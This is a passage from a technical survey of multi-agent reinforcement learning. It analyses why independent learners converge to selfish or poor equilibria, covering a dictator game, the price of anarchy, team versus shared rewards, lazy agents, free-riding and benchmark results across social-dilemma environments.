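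The assumption about visits matters in the dictator game because the gradient for an action in state s is proportional to how often play visits s. If every episode starts in state 1 and agent 1 always chooses task 1, play never reaches state 2, so agent 2 gets no signal there and never learns to stop blocking. If episodes can start in any of the three states, agent 2 can gain 0.05 on the first step of each episode that starts in state 2 by choosing task 3 there, so (1, 2, 3) in every state is no longer an equilibrium. For γ above 1/3, the greedy policy is then the only stationary Nash equilibrium, so independent gradient ascent converges to it if it converges at all.

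*On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria* (Giannou, Lotidis et al., 2022) examines whether learning converges in general stochastic games, with no restriction on how the agents' rewards relate. It assumes that every step has some chance of ending the episode and that every state is visited under every policy. Some of its results concern strict equilibria, in which each agent's policy is deterministic and any change to it makes that agent worse off. If learning starts close enough to a strict equilibrium and the step sizes are suitable, the policies converge to it with probability as close to 1 as desired. This holds even when agents estimate their gradients only from the rewards they receive. With a small change to the algorithm, the policies reach the equilibrium exactly after a finite number of updates.

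With random starting states, the greedy policy in the dictator game is a strict equilibrium, so the theorem applies to it, but the guarantee is only local. Giannou and colleagues explain that no global guarantee is possible for games in general, because a game can have several equilibria, learning can cycle, and unlucky noise can push the agents away from an equilibrium they had nearly reached.

*Gradient play in stochastic games* gives an explicit formula for a distance within which exact gradient ascent is sure to converge, and that distance can be very small. For the dictator game, with γ = 0.99 and starting states chosen evenly, it is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, measured in action probabilities. Learners with random initial policies start much farther away than that. The formula is a worst-case bound, and the real region of attraction is probably far larger, but the theorem can't explain why every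 run ended at the greedy policy.

The order of the equilibrium calculation better explains why the learners reach the greedy policy. Agents 2 and 3 each have a best action in state 2 that doesn't depend on what anyone else does. Once they have learned it, agent 1 has a best action in state 2, and then one in state 1. After that, agents 2 and 3 have a best action in state 1 as well. The agents don't have to coordinate at any stage, so learners with reasonably accurate value estimates should reach the greedy policy from almost any starting point.

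### Games with a potential

Stronger guarantees exist for Markov potential games. These games have a single function Φ of the joint policy, called the potential, that changes by exactly as much as an agent's return whenever that agent alone changes its policy. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021) proved in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* that independent policy gradient reaches an approximate Nash equilibrium in these games from any starting policy. Getting within ε of equilibrium takes on the order of 1/ε² updates with exact gradients and 1/ε⁶ with gradients estimated from samples. The proof works because when each agent follows the gradient of its own return, the agents together follow the gradient of Φ.

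The result guarantees that one of the joint policies produced during learning is close to equilibrium, though not necessarily the last one. It also doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents approach. Leonardos and colleagues note that different equilibria can give the agents different returns and that learning may not reach the highest value of Φ.

The policies that maximize Φ can be bad for the group. The Prisoner's Dilemma above is a potential game, even though Leonardos and colleagues present potential games as the standard model of coordination, with all agents' interests aligned through Φ. Its potential is Φ = −p − q, since raising p by any amount lowers both U₁ and Φ by that amount. The total return is p + q, which equals −Φ. Independent policy gradient is sure to increase Φ, and each increase lowers the total return until both agents always defect.

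The dictator game is not an exact Markov potential game. Suppose agents 2 and 3 both choose task 3 in state 1, and agent 3 chooses task 1 in state 2. Agent 2 gains by choosing task 3 over task 1 in state 2, but only if agent 1 moves the game to that state. If the game had an exact potential, agent 1's gain from moving to state 2 would have to change by the same amount when agent 2 switches between those tasks. It doesn't change, because agent 1 gets 3 from task 2 whichever one agent 2 chooses.

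Leonardos and colleagues give a similar warning with a two-state game in which one agent is rewarded only in the first state and the other only in the second. The agents' actions don't affect their immediate rewards, so each state looks harmless in isolation. But both agents influence which state comes next, and their interests in that choice are directly opposed. In the dictator game, too, most of the damage comes from the choice of the next state.

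### Other routes to a guarantee

Other work studies single-controller games, in which one agent controls the transitions. *Optimistic Policy Gradient in Multi-Player Markov Games with a Single Controller* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2023) proves that a modified policy gradient converges to approximate Nash equilibria in these games if they also satisfy a condition called equilibrium collapse. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, agents may coordinate through a shared random signal, and none gains by committing in advance to ignore it. Equilibrium collapse means that if each agent instead follows its own part of such an equilibrium independently, the result is a Nash equilibrium.

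The dictator game has a single controller but fails this condition. Suppose that in state 1 a shared signal calls for (1, 2, 3) a quarter of the time and (2, 3, 1) otherwise, with greedy play in the other states. No agent gains by ignoring the signal, but without it agent 1 would choose task 1 at random a quarter of the time, which is not a best response for γ above 1/3. Anagnostides and colleagues doubt that the single-controller assumption can be relaxed much, because computing stationary Nash equilibria is already hard in two-player games where the players take turns.

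*Approximate Global Convergence of Independent Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to guaranteeing that IQL reaches the joint optimum. Each agent has its own local state and a reward that depends only on that state and its own action, and the goal is to maximize total reward. The agents explore with fixed policies while they learn, which removes much of the non-stationarity. Jin and colleagues proved that IQL then approaches the joint optimum, up to an error proportional to the "dependence level". This number, between 0 and 1, measures how far the transitions are from being fully independent, meaning that each agent's state evolves independently of the others' states and actions.

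At a dependence level of 0, no agent can affect another, so the individual optima add up to the joint optimum. If each agent in the dictator game had its own copy of the shared state, the level would be 8/9. Agents 2 and 3 cannot predict the next of three states from their own actions, and independent guesses would both be right only one time in nine. At that level the theorem allows a very large error. (The game also breaks the assumption about rewards, because agents on the same task split its benefit.)

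More recent work widens the range of games but still aims at Nash equilibria:

- *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (2025) covers potential games in which the environment itself responds to the agents' policies. It shows that independent policy gradient still converges, with the final policies doing so in the limit.
- *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (2025) gives the first proof of convergence to Nash equilibrium for policy gradient in a broad class of two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss.
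- *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026) deals with games that have only an approximate potential, including congestion games, in which agents compete for shared resources. It also describes a result for agents that see only part of the state, which needs no communication but requires that the agents' actions not affect one another's transitions or observations.

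The last of these results is the most relevant to the larger experiment because the satellites' competition for tasks resembles a congestion game. None of the results gives a reason to expect the joint optimum in the dictator game, where the greedy equilibrium is the only one that remains when every state is visited.

### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy measures how much a group can lose at equilibrium. It is the best possible total divided by the total at the worst equilibrium, so a value of 1 means that nothing is lost. In the dictator game the joint optimum earns 6 a step and the greedy equilibrium earns 3.2 a step in the long run, which gives

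6 / 3.2 = 1.875

Over a ten-step episode, the ratio between the total rewards of the two fixed policies is lower, 60/37.8 or about 1.59, because the greedy policy earns 9 on its first step.

These ratios depend on numbers that have no effect on agent 1's choice. Suppose all the benefits of agents 2 and 3 in state 1 are k times as large and everything else stays the same. Agent 1's rewards haven't changed, so it still defects, and the group still ends up with 3.2 a step. But (1, 2, 3) now earns 2 + 4k a step, so the price of anarchy is at least (2 + 4k)/3.2. That is about 13 for k = 10 and 126 for k = 100, and it grows without limit as k increases. Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2020) point out more generally in *D3C* that Nash equilibria can be arbitrarily bad, for individual agents as well as for the group.

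In some kinds of games, there is a limit to how much worse an equilibrium can be than the best outcome for the group. The standard example is a choice between two roads, where one always takes an hour and the other takes a number of hours equal to the share of drivers using it. Every driver takes the second road, because it is never slower, and the average trip takes an hour. A planner would send half the drivers each way, for an average of 45 minutes. The ratio of the two averages, called the price of anarchy, is 4/3. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) reports that it can't be higher in any road network with many small drivers and travel times that rise linearly with traffic. Such bounds depend on a limit to how much agents can harm one another, and the dictator game has no such limit when the others' stakes can be any size.

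The measure is hard to apply to larger systems because computing it requires both the best joint policy and the worst equilibrium, which Gemp and colleagues note is intractable in general. They derived a local version instead, an upper bound that agents can estimate from how their losses change as they learn. For potential games, *Convergence and Price of Anarchy Guarantees of the Softmax Policy Gradient* (2022) gives a convergence result and limits on the price of anarchy.

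### Is the reward at fault, or the method?

Garrido-Merchán proposes using the price of anarchy to distinguish a learning failure from an equilibrium. If independent learners fall short of a planner by exactly the price of anarchy, the system is working as specified, and only a larger gap indicates a learning failure. By this standard, IQL and IPPO made no error in the dictator game. They earned the 37.8 that the greedy equilibrium gives over ten steps, and no agent could have earned more by changing only its own policy.

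On this view the fault lies in the reward. The designers gave agent 1 a reward of 3 for ruining the others' prospects and 2 for sparing them, and agent 1 learned to maximise its reward. A better optimiser would find the same policy sooner. In the road example, the remedy is a toll equal to the delay each driver causes. The equivalent here would be to subtract from agent 1's reward the 3.8 a step that agents 2 and 3 lose when it keeps the game in state 2. That would leave agent 1 with −0.8 a step, and for a patient agent the greedy policy would no longer be an equilibrium.

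Garrido-Merchán's test is too lenient when a game has several equilibria, because it compares the learners with the worst one. A related measure, the price of stability, uses the best equilibrium instead. If every episode starts in state 1 and equilibria may rely on threats to block, the best equilibrium in the dictator game is the joint optimum, and the price of stability is 1. One could then say that the learners chose the wrong equilibrium, but the better one requires agents 2 and 3 to act against their own reward in states 2 and 3. Independent learners that explore those states have no reason to keep doing so.

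The opposing view is that a method offered for group tasks should be judged by the group's return. Holder and colleagues wanted the highest total benefit from a satellite constellation, and individual rewards were only a means to that end. Losing more than a third of the available benefit is just as bad for a satellite operator if the result is an equilibrium.

REDA's result supports this view, because REDA also learned from individual rewards and reached 60. The greedy outcome came from combining individual rewards with agents that each choose their own action to maximise them. Changing either part can help, so the reward is only part of the cause.

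The two views are based on the same facts but are useful for different purposes. The group's return is the right measure for comparing methods of running a constellation, and IQL and IPPO failed by that measure. When trying to fix the failure, it matters more that the outcome is an equilibrium, because that means longer training and better exploration won't help.

In environments too large to solve by hand, researchers can test for an equilibrium by freezing all the agents but one, retraining that agent on its own reward, and measuring how much it gains. The largest such gain across all agents is called the Nash gap. It is zero for the greedy policy in the dictator game. For (1, 2, 3), with agents 2 and 3 free to take their best tasks in state 2, it is 8.5 over ten steps, because agent 1 could earn 28.5 instead of 20. A clear gain shows that the original training stopped short of equilibrium,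 but finding no gain is weaker evidence that it reached one, since the retraining may have missed an improvement too.

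## Would a shared team reward have prevented it?

At any commonly used discount factor, a team reward would have removed the dictator's reason to choose task 2. It would not have guaranteed the joint optimum, because the game then has a second, slightly worse outcome that no agent can improve on alone. COMA, the only method in the dictator experiment that used a team reward, ended in that outcome.

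### The dictator game with one reward for everyone

The benefit matrices that Holder and colleagues published are enough to calculate what a team reward would have changed for IQL and IPPO. If every agent received the sum of the three agents' benefits, the greedy policy (2, 3, 1) would give each agent 9 on the first step and 3.2 on every later step, all in state 2.

If agent 1 instead always chooses task 1 while agents 2 and 3 stay on tasks 3 and 1, the game remains in state 1 and the group earns 5.5 a step, as it did under COMA. Agent 1 collects less itself, but its reward is now the group's total. Compared with the greedy policy, that reward is 3.5 lower on the first step and 2.3 higher on each later one, so the discounted total is higher for any γ above about 0.60. At γ = 0.99, it is 550, against 325.8 for the greedy policy.

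Agents already in state 2 can also get back. Agent 1's first step on task 1 in state 2 earns the group only 0.15, but the group is ahead again by the third step. So with a team reward and a typical discount factor, the greedy policy is no longer an equilibrium.

With agent 1 on task 1, the choices of agents 2 and 3 give these totals per step:

| | Agent 3 on task 1 | Agent 3 on task 2 | Agent 3 on task 3 |
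|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 2 on task 1** | 1.67 | 1 | 3 |
| **Agent 2 on task 2** | 4.5 | 3 | 6 |
| **Agent 2 on task 3** | 5.5 | 5 | 4.5 |

The joint optimum, (1, 2, 3), earns 6. COMA stopped at (1, 3, 1), which earns 5.5. If agent 2 alone moves from there to task 2, the total drops to 4.5. If agent 3 alone moves, the total is at most 5. Agent 1 can't raise the total alone, since a trip to state 2 and back earns 9 + 0.15 over two steps, less than the 11 from staying. With discounting, this holds for γ above about 0.65. So (1, 3, 1) is a Nash equilibrium under the team reward, and the group reaches 6 only if agents 2 and 3 switch together.

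Under individual rewards, agent 1 could gain by deviating from the joint optimum. Under a team reward, no agent can, because any such gain would raise the shared total above its maximum. Garrido-Merchán proves this and also shows that an equilibrium under a team reward need not be the joint optimum. In his example, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Both receive 0 if they both choose 0, K if they both choose 1, and −P if they differ. Both choosing 0 is an equilibrium for any positive P, however large K is.

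### Relative overgeneralisation

Learners with a shared reward often end up at a poor equilibrium because they learn while their partners are still trying things out. Garrido-Merchán illustrates this with a penalty game, in which both agents receive the number in the cell:

| | Agent 2: action 0 | Agent 2: action 1 | Agent 2: action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: action 0** | 10 | −20 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: action 1** | −20 | 6 | 0 |
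| **Agent 1: action 2** | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The game has three equilibria without randomisation, worth 10, 6 and 4. A single controller choosing both actions would take the 10 immediately. An independent learner whose partner explores evenly sees these averages instead:

- action 0: (10 − 20 + 0)/3 = −3.33
- action 1: (−20 + 6 + 0)/3 = −4.67
- action 2: (0 + 0 + 4)/3 = 1.33

Action 2 looks best to one agent and, because the game is symmetric, to its partner too. Two independent Q-learners therefore settle on it and get a reward of 4. If one agent then tries action 0 alone, it gets 0. Action 0 becomes the better choice only when the partner already takes it more than 55% of the time, assuming the partner splits its remaining choices evenly between the other two actions.

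This is relative overgeneralisation. The agents' interests agree completely, and each learner's averages are correct, but they are taken over partners that will behave differently later.

The same effect could have led COMA to (1, 3, 1). If all three agents explore evenly in state 1, the average team reward when agent 2 chooses task 1, 2 or 3 is 2.13, 3.80 or 4.63, respectively. For agent 3, the averages are 4.63, 2.13 and 3.80. Neither agent influences the next state, so later rewards don't change these rankings. Agent 2 therefore favors task 3 and agent 3 favors task 1, and agent 1 then does best in the long run by choosing task 1.

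The order of learning matters, though. If agent 1 settles on task 1 while the others are still exploring, task 3 has the highest average reward for both agent 2 and agent 3. Once both choose task 3, agent 2 would gain by moving to task 2 and agent 3 by moving to task 1, so the group could end at either equilibrium.

Larger cooperative tasks also often start learners off in the wrong direction. *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies* (2025) studies games in which the agents' interests don't conflict. In most of the original tasks, the expected policy gradient initially pointed away from the optimum, because untrained agents rarely all cooperate at once. To study a different problem, the researchers had to make the games more forgiving. In a foraging task, for instance, they cut the penalty for failed cooperation from 0.1 to 0.015.

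### Could COMA not tell whose action earned the reward?

Holder and colleagues instead attribute COMA's result to difficulty separating the agents' effects on the joint reward. This is the credit assignment problem, in which several agents act, receive a single shared reward, and must each work out how much their own action contributed to it. In the table above, agent 2's move from task 3 to task 2 changes the total by at most 2, while agent 3's exploration can change it by 3.

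Poor credit assignment could have contributed, but perfect credit assignment would not have moved the agents from (1, 3, 1). If agent 3 knew exactly how each of its choices affected the total, it would compare 5.5 for task 1, 5 for task 2 and 4.5 for task 3, and stay on task 1. COMA's counterfactual comparisons change one agent's action at a time, so they can't reveal an improvement that requires two agents to change together.

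A general result in *Towards Global Optimality in Cooperative MARL with the Transformation And Distillation Framework* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2022) supports this account. The paper proves that policy-gradient methods with a separate policy for each agent, such as COMA, can converge to a suboptimal joint policy under a shared reward. In some tasks, a whole region of starting policies leads to the worse outcome if the learning rate is small enough. In the paper's example, two agents receive a reward of 10, 5 or 1 when their choices match, depending on the choice, and −30 when they don't. Once the agents have settled on the outcome worth 5, they can't raise the probability of getting 10 without raising the probability of getting −30 by more.

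To fix this, Ye and colleagues have the agents choose one after another during training, each seeing the earlier choices, and then train separate policies to imitate the result. In the dictator game, agent 3 could see that agent 2 had taken task 2 and would respond by choosing task 3.

Several small experiments would separate the two explanations. The dictator game has only 27 joint actions in each of three states, so an experimenter could replace COMA's learned critic with exact values. If the runs still ended at (1, 3, 1), errors in credit assignment could not be the cause, but if they reached (1, 2, 3), those errors probably were. The experimenter could also start the agents at (1, 2, 3). That policy is an equilibrium too, so agents with accurate credit should stay there, while agents with badly wrong credit might drift away. Finally, if coordination is the problem, different starting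 policies should lead some runs to a reward of 60 over ten steps and others to 55.

*Action-Graph Policies* (2026) provides related evidence from a game in which exactly K of N agents must choose a particular action. Adding a penalty for miscoordination sharply reduced the success of every baseline method, but policies that represent how one agent's action depends on another's remained robust. Removing the links between agents while keeping the extra capacity reduced performance to about the level of independent learners, so the robustness in this game came from the links rather than the size of the network.

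### Lazy agents

A shared reward can also lead one agent to do almost nothing, which researchers call the lazy-agent problem. If one agent learns a useful policy first, its partner already receives a good reward, and the partner's own experiments mostly interfere and lower that reward. The partner may then learn to stay out of the way, even though two active agents would do better.

It also occurs in language models. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied a system in which one agent plans a solution to a mathematics problem and another carries out the steps. Both receive credit only for the final answer. To measure an agent's influence, the researchers blocked the model's attention to one of that agent's messages and recorded how much the predictions for the next message changed. Before training, both agents had substantial influence.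 After training, the second agent mostly copied or summarised the planner's messages, or left its replies blank.

Accuracy on 500 mathematics problems was 75.0% before training and 74.4% after, a difference of three problems. Prompting the trained system for substantial replies raised its accuracy to 75.6%. These differences are too small to show much about accuracy, so the fall in the second agent's influence is better evidence of laziness.

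Part of the cause was that the training objective divides each attempt's contribution by its number of turns. If a two-turn and a four-turn conversation both reach the right answer, each turn in the shorter one gets twice the weight. Blank and copied replies tend to go with shorter conversations, so training reinforces them. Removing the division reduced the laziness but didn't eliminate it. No agent was penalized for working, so self-interest could not explain why it stopped.

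### Free-riding when effort has a price

The situation changes if each agent pays for its own effort. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, gave each agent the reward

uᵢ = R(a₁, …, aₙ) − cᵢ(aᵢ)

where R is shared and cᵢ is agent i's private cost. For two agents in a symmetric game, they define the degree of free-riding, δ, as the difference between the agents' expected costs at equilibrium. When δ is zero, both agents bear the same cost.

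In their simplest example, both agents receive 1 if at least one of them works, and working costs 0.4. If only one works, the worker gets 0.6 and the idle agent gets 1. This is an equilibrium because the worker would fall to 0 by stopping and the idle agent would fall to 0.6 by starting. It is also the joint optimum, with a total of 1.6 against 1.2 if both work. Free-riding in this sense is unequal, but it doesn't always harm the group, so it isn't always selfish convergence.

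Qu and colleagues' remedy is strategic risk aversion. Each agent trains against an imagined partner that tries to make it do badly but pays a penalty for straying from the real partner's policy. A parameter τ sets how risk-averse the agent is, and a larger τ makes the penalty smaller. Their theorem says that if

τ > C/δ²

then no equilibrium among such agents has a degree of free-riding above δ. The constant C depends on the game and on how much the agents randomise. To halve the permitted free-riding, the bound requires four times as much risk aversion. The reasoning is simple: an idle agent depends entirely on its partner, so it loses the most if the partner stops working.

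One test of the idea used a small cooking game. Delivering an onion to a pot earned both agents 10, but each agent lost 0.2 for every move and 2 for a collision. IPPO always ended with one agent avoiding movement and the other doing the work. When two idle agents from different runs were paired, the task didn't get done. With the risk-averse version of IPPO, both agents worked and earned more, even with their original partners, so free-riding did reduce the group's reward in this game.

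The private penalties for moving make this a mixed case, because an agent that stays still avoids its own penalty. In another of their experiments, which had no such penalties, two chasers shared a reward of 1 for catching a runner, and IPPO still learned policies that resembled free-riding. These policies did slightly better than the risk-averse ones in training but much worse with a new partner or a new runner. An uneven division of work can therefore arise without any selfish incentive, and it may not show up in the training score.

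### Does optimism help?

An agent can also be too cautious about its partner, as the learners in the penalty game were. Optimistic methods give more weight to good outcomes, on the assumption that the partner will learn to cooperate. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, replace the ordinary average with one that increases with

(1/β) log E[ exp(βQ) ]

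where Q is the value of a joint action and β sets the degree of optimism. As β approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary average. In the penalty game at β = 0.1, an agent facing an evenly exploring partner would value the three actions at 2.50, −0.14 and 1.52. Action 0, the one that can lead to 10, now looks best.

In the researchers' first experiment, both agents received identical rewards on a grid, and the best joint position carried a penalty of 10 if one agent strayed. The ordinary learner spent most of its time at a safer but worse equilibrium, while the optimistic learner mostly stayed at the optimum. The researchers computed the values exactly instead of estimating them from experience, so noisy credit assignment is unlikely to explain the difference.

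The gain was small on a harder task, in which two agents balance a ball on a table. Over ten runs, the best optimistic version averaged 169.2 (standard deviation 1.6) and independent Q-learning averaged 167.1 (standard deviation 4.1).

Optimism has to take effect before the agents settle. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking* also proves that, once policies are deterministic, the points where optimistic learning can settle are still exactly the Nash equilibria. Optimistic agents that had already settled on (1, 3, 1) would therefore stay there. If they were still exploring, with agent 1 on task 1, strong optimism would favour task 2 for agent 2 and task 3 for agent 3, because those choices can lead to a reward of 6.

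Risk aversion and optimism have opposite effects, so neither is a general solution. Risk aversion helped when an agent relied too much on its partner, and optimism helped when an agent trusted its partner too little.

### Hidden gifts

Sometimes the difficulty is credit assignment. Malenfant and Richards (2026), in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, built a grid with two agents, two locked doors and one key. An agent gets 0.5 for opening its own door, and both get another 1 if both doors open. For both doors to open, the first agent has to drop the key after using it. It loses nothing by doing so, because it has no further use for the key. But the other agent can't tell whether anyone left the key for it, which is why the researchers call the act a hidden gift.

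Agents trained with IPPO, MAPPO, COMA, QMIX and several other methods all ended up opening both doors less often than agents acting at random. IPPO and MAPPO agents still opened their own doors, but COMA and QMIX agents mostly failed to do even that. Telling agents whether they held the key and whether their door was open didn't solve the problem.

Showing each agent its own previous action helped. Simple policy-gradient agents, which had failed before, then did much better than random, although their results varied widely. With its last action as an input, an agent with memory could connect dropping the key to the reward that came later. Adding a correction to the gradient made success more consistent. COMA, MAPPO and QMIX still failed with the extra input. Malenfant and Richards suspect that the clipping in PPO-based methods is part of the problem, but they haven't established why.

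A selfish incentive can't explain these failures, since giving up the key never reduced an agent's reward and could increase it. The policy-gradient agents also improved without any change to the reward.

### The gridworld stag hunt

One experiment shows how easy it is to confuse these causes. In *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024) put two IPPO agents on a five-by-five grid with a stag and two plants. Each agent was rewarded individually, receiving 25 if both reached the stag together, 2 for reaching a plant, and −1 for reaching the stag alone. In three of the eight variants, all with a randomly moving stag, the agents almost always foraged. Their combined reward was about 4, compared with 50 for a successful joint hunt.

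Neither agent gained at the other's expense by foraging, so the poor group result under individual rewards isn't evidence of selfishness. Hunting together was best for each of them, and it was an equilibrium in the simple game the grid was based on. Yasir and colleagues describe mutual foraging as the risk-dominant equilibrium, meaning the safer one when the partner's choice is uncertain, but their rewards don't fit that description in the simple game. If the partner hunts with probability p, hunting earns 25p − (1 − p) on average, which is more than the 2 from foraging once p exceeds about 12%. The harder part was probably getting two untrained agents onto a moving stag's square at the same time.

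Further training supports that reading. For 500 rounds, the researchers removed the reward for foraging, then restored it. The agents kept hunting often enough to earn far more than before. Yasir and colleagues also trained a single controller to move both agents and maximise their combined reward, but it did poorly in the same three variants. The controller had no conflict of interest and no partner to coordinate with, so something else, most likely exploration, must have held it back.

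### How to tell the two failures apart

An experimenter can separate a bad incentive from a learning failure by changing the reward while keeping the learner fixed. In the dictator game, the experimenter would run IPPO once with individual rewards and once with a team reward, using the same networks, inputs and training time. The team reward should be the mean of the three benefits, because the sum would be larger and its size could affect learning. If agent 1 returns to task 1 under the team reward, the individual reward caused the greedy outcome.

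To test the learner, keep the reward fixed and change how the agents learn. Under a team reward, a method that lets agents 2 and 3 switch together should raise the return from 55 to 60. Under individual rewards, it should make no difference, because agent 1 still earns more from task 2. The predicted returns over ten steps, for fixed policies, are:

| | Agents that learn separately | Agents that can switch together |
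|---|---|---|
| **Individual rewards** | 37.8 | 37.8 |
| **Team reward** | 55 or 60 | 60 |

So far, experiments have covered only the left-hand column.

The new learning method must leave the agents' goal unchanged. REDA's solver changes that goal by choosing the tasks with the highest combined value, so REDA's success can't show that better learning alone would have avoided the greedy outcome. If neither a team reward nor joint control helps, as in the three hardest stag hunts, the next step is to check whether the agents experience the better outcome often enough to learn from it.

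## How often do independent learners turn greedy in larger environments?

In environments larger than the dictator game, agents must learn to move around, find resources and deal with one another before they can do anything selfish. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) provided some early evidence in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, where they trained pairs of independent deep Q-learners, each on its own reward, in two grid games, Gathering and Wolfpack.

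In Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 each, and a new apple appears a fixed time after an agent takes the old one. Agents can fire a beam, and two hits remove a rival from the game for a while. Hitting a rival earns nothing, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often if apples were slow to return or if rivals were removed for a long time. They fired less when apples were plentiful.

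Agents with a higher discount factor were more aggressive, because the benefit of removing a rival comes later. Similarly, a patient dictator in the dictator game has more to gain from moving to state 2. But in Gathering, even patient agents did not learn to attack when apples returned faster than one agent could collect them. The algorithm and the type of reward were the same throughout, so the difference came from the environment.

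In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey, and when one of them touches it, every wolf within a set distance receives a reward. The reward is larger if both wolves are within that distance. Increasing either this bonus or the distance led the agents to hunt together more often.

The payoffs in Gathering and Wolfpack both resemble a Prisoner's Dilemma, but larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to what is hard to learn in each game. In Gathering, it is harder to aim a beam at a moving rival than to pick apples, while in Wolfpack it is harder to hunt as a pair than alone.

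### Nine environments and two kinds of reward

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *SocialJax*, a suite of nine grid environments adapted mainly from an earlier benchmark, Melting Pot. All nine are meant to be social dilemmas, in which each agent can sometimes gain by defecting, but all do worse if all defect. Guo and colleagues trained IPPO in every environment, once with individual rewards and once with a team reward, a comparison the dictator experiment did not include. The table gives the group's mean return after training.

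| Environment | Individual reward | Team reward | Team ÷ individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 | 164 | 4.2 |
| Harvest: Open | 67 | 420 | 6.3 |
| Harvest: Closed | 71 | 338 | 4.8 |
| Harvest: Partnership | 69 | 342 | 5.0 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 970 | – |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 726 | 1.6 |
| Mushrooms | 232 | 398 | 1.7 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 505 | 4.8 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | 144 | 227 | 1.6 |

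The team reward did better in all nine environments, and in most of them by a factor of four or more.

Coins has the simplest rules. Two agents share a room, and each coin has the colour of one of them. An agent gets 1 for taking any coin, but if the coin is the partner's colour, the partner loses 2. An agent with an individual reward therefore has no incentive to avoid the partner's coins. In the individual-reward runs, agents had a return of 39 and took about 101 coins of their own colour, which implies that they also took about 62 of the partner's. With a team reward, both the return and the number of own-colour coins were 164, so the agents took almost none of the partner's.

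In Harvest: Open, seven agents pick apples worth 1 each. A picked apple grows back with a probability of 2.5% if at least three other apples are nearby, 0.5% if there are two, 0.1% if there is one, and never if there are none. Taking the last apple in a patch earns 1 and destroys the patch for everyone. An agent that spares the last apple gives up that reward, and any of the other six may take the apple anyway. Agents with individual rewards left an average of about one apple on the map, compared with 24 under a team reward.

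Clean Up also has seven agents and apples worth 1. The apples grow only while a nearby river is clean enough, and cleaning the river takes time and earns the cleaner no reward. With individual rewards, the agents collected practically no apples and cleaned about 9 tiles of the river, compared with 110 with a team reward.

These outcomes differ from the dictator game in who benefits. A group total of 67 apples in Harvest: Open is less than 10 per agent, while the team-reward agents averaged 60 each, so the typical agent is also worse off, as in mutual defection. None of the nine environments gives one agent the dictator's sole control over the next state. The published returns are group totals, so they don't show whether some agents benefited in particular runs.

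The main IPPO runs used one network for all the agents. Guo and colleagues repeated the comparison with a separate network for each agent and got nearly identical training curves. Parameter sharing is therefore unlikely to explain the greedy outcomes here, which also makes it a less likely explanation for the dictator result.

### How much sharing is enough?

Individual and team rewards are the two ends of a scale. Reward exchange covers the values in between. Each agent keeps a fraction s of its own reward and distributes the rest equally among the other n − 1 agents, so that agent i learns from

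uᵢ = s rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) · Σ rⱼ, summed over the other agents j.

At s = 1 this is the individual reward, and at s = 1/n it is the team reward divided by n. Groups of different sizes are easier to compare through the exchange ratio, which is the weight on another agent's reward divided by the weight on one's own:

ρ = (1 − s) / ((n − 1) s)

The ratio ρ ranges from 0 for individual rewards to 1 for a team reward. With seven agents and ρ = 0.5, each agent keeps a quarter of its own reward and receives an eighth of each other agent's reward.

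Guo and colleagues trained IPPO at three intermediate ratios. The last column gives the smallest ratio whose return was within 5% of the best.

| Environment | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.75 | Smallest sufficient ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 93 | 162 | 163 | 0.5 |
| Harvest: Open | 70 | 283 | 393 | 1 |
| Harvest: Closed | 191 | 311 | 323 | 0.75 |
| Harvest: Partnership | 136 | 292 | 328 | 0.75 |
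| Clean Up | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 0.5 |
| Coop Mining | 727 | 741 | 729 | 0.25 |
| Mushrooms | 342 | 415 | 410 | 0.5 |
| Gift Refinement | 184 | 299 | 342 | 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | 233 | 260 | 226 | 0.5 |

The results in Coins closely match what the game's payoffs predict. If ρ is the weight an agent puts on its partner's reward relative to its own, taking the partner's coin is worth 1 − 2ρ to the agent, and leaving it for the partner to collect is worth ρ. Taking the coin is better when ρ is below 1/3 and is always a net loss when ρ is above 1/2. The trained agents were greedy at ρ = 0.25 and almost fully cooperative at ρ = 0.5.

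In Clean Up, agents earned 1,780 with half-way reward sharing but only 970 with a full team reward. Results at the intermediate ratios varied a lot between runs (the standard deviation at 0.5 was 340), but the difference is still large. Guo and colleagues suggest that the full team reward did worse because of the credit assignment and lazy-agent problems.

Moving from a team reward to ρ = 0.5 could give each agent a clearer signal. As a rough estimate, if the seven agents' apple counts vary independently and by the same amount, an agent's own apples account for 1/7 (about 14%) of the variance in its reward under a team reward and 40% at ρ = 0.5. At ρ = 0.5, a cleaner receives half as much reward for an apple another agent eats as for one it eats itself, so cleaning can still be worthwhile. MAPPO, which has a central critic, also did well in Clean Up. This fits the explanation, although no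 experiment isolated the cause.

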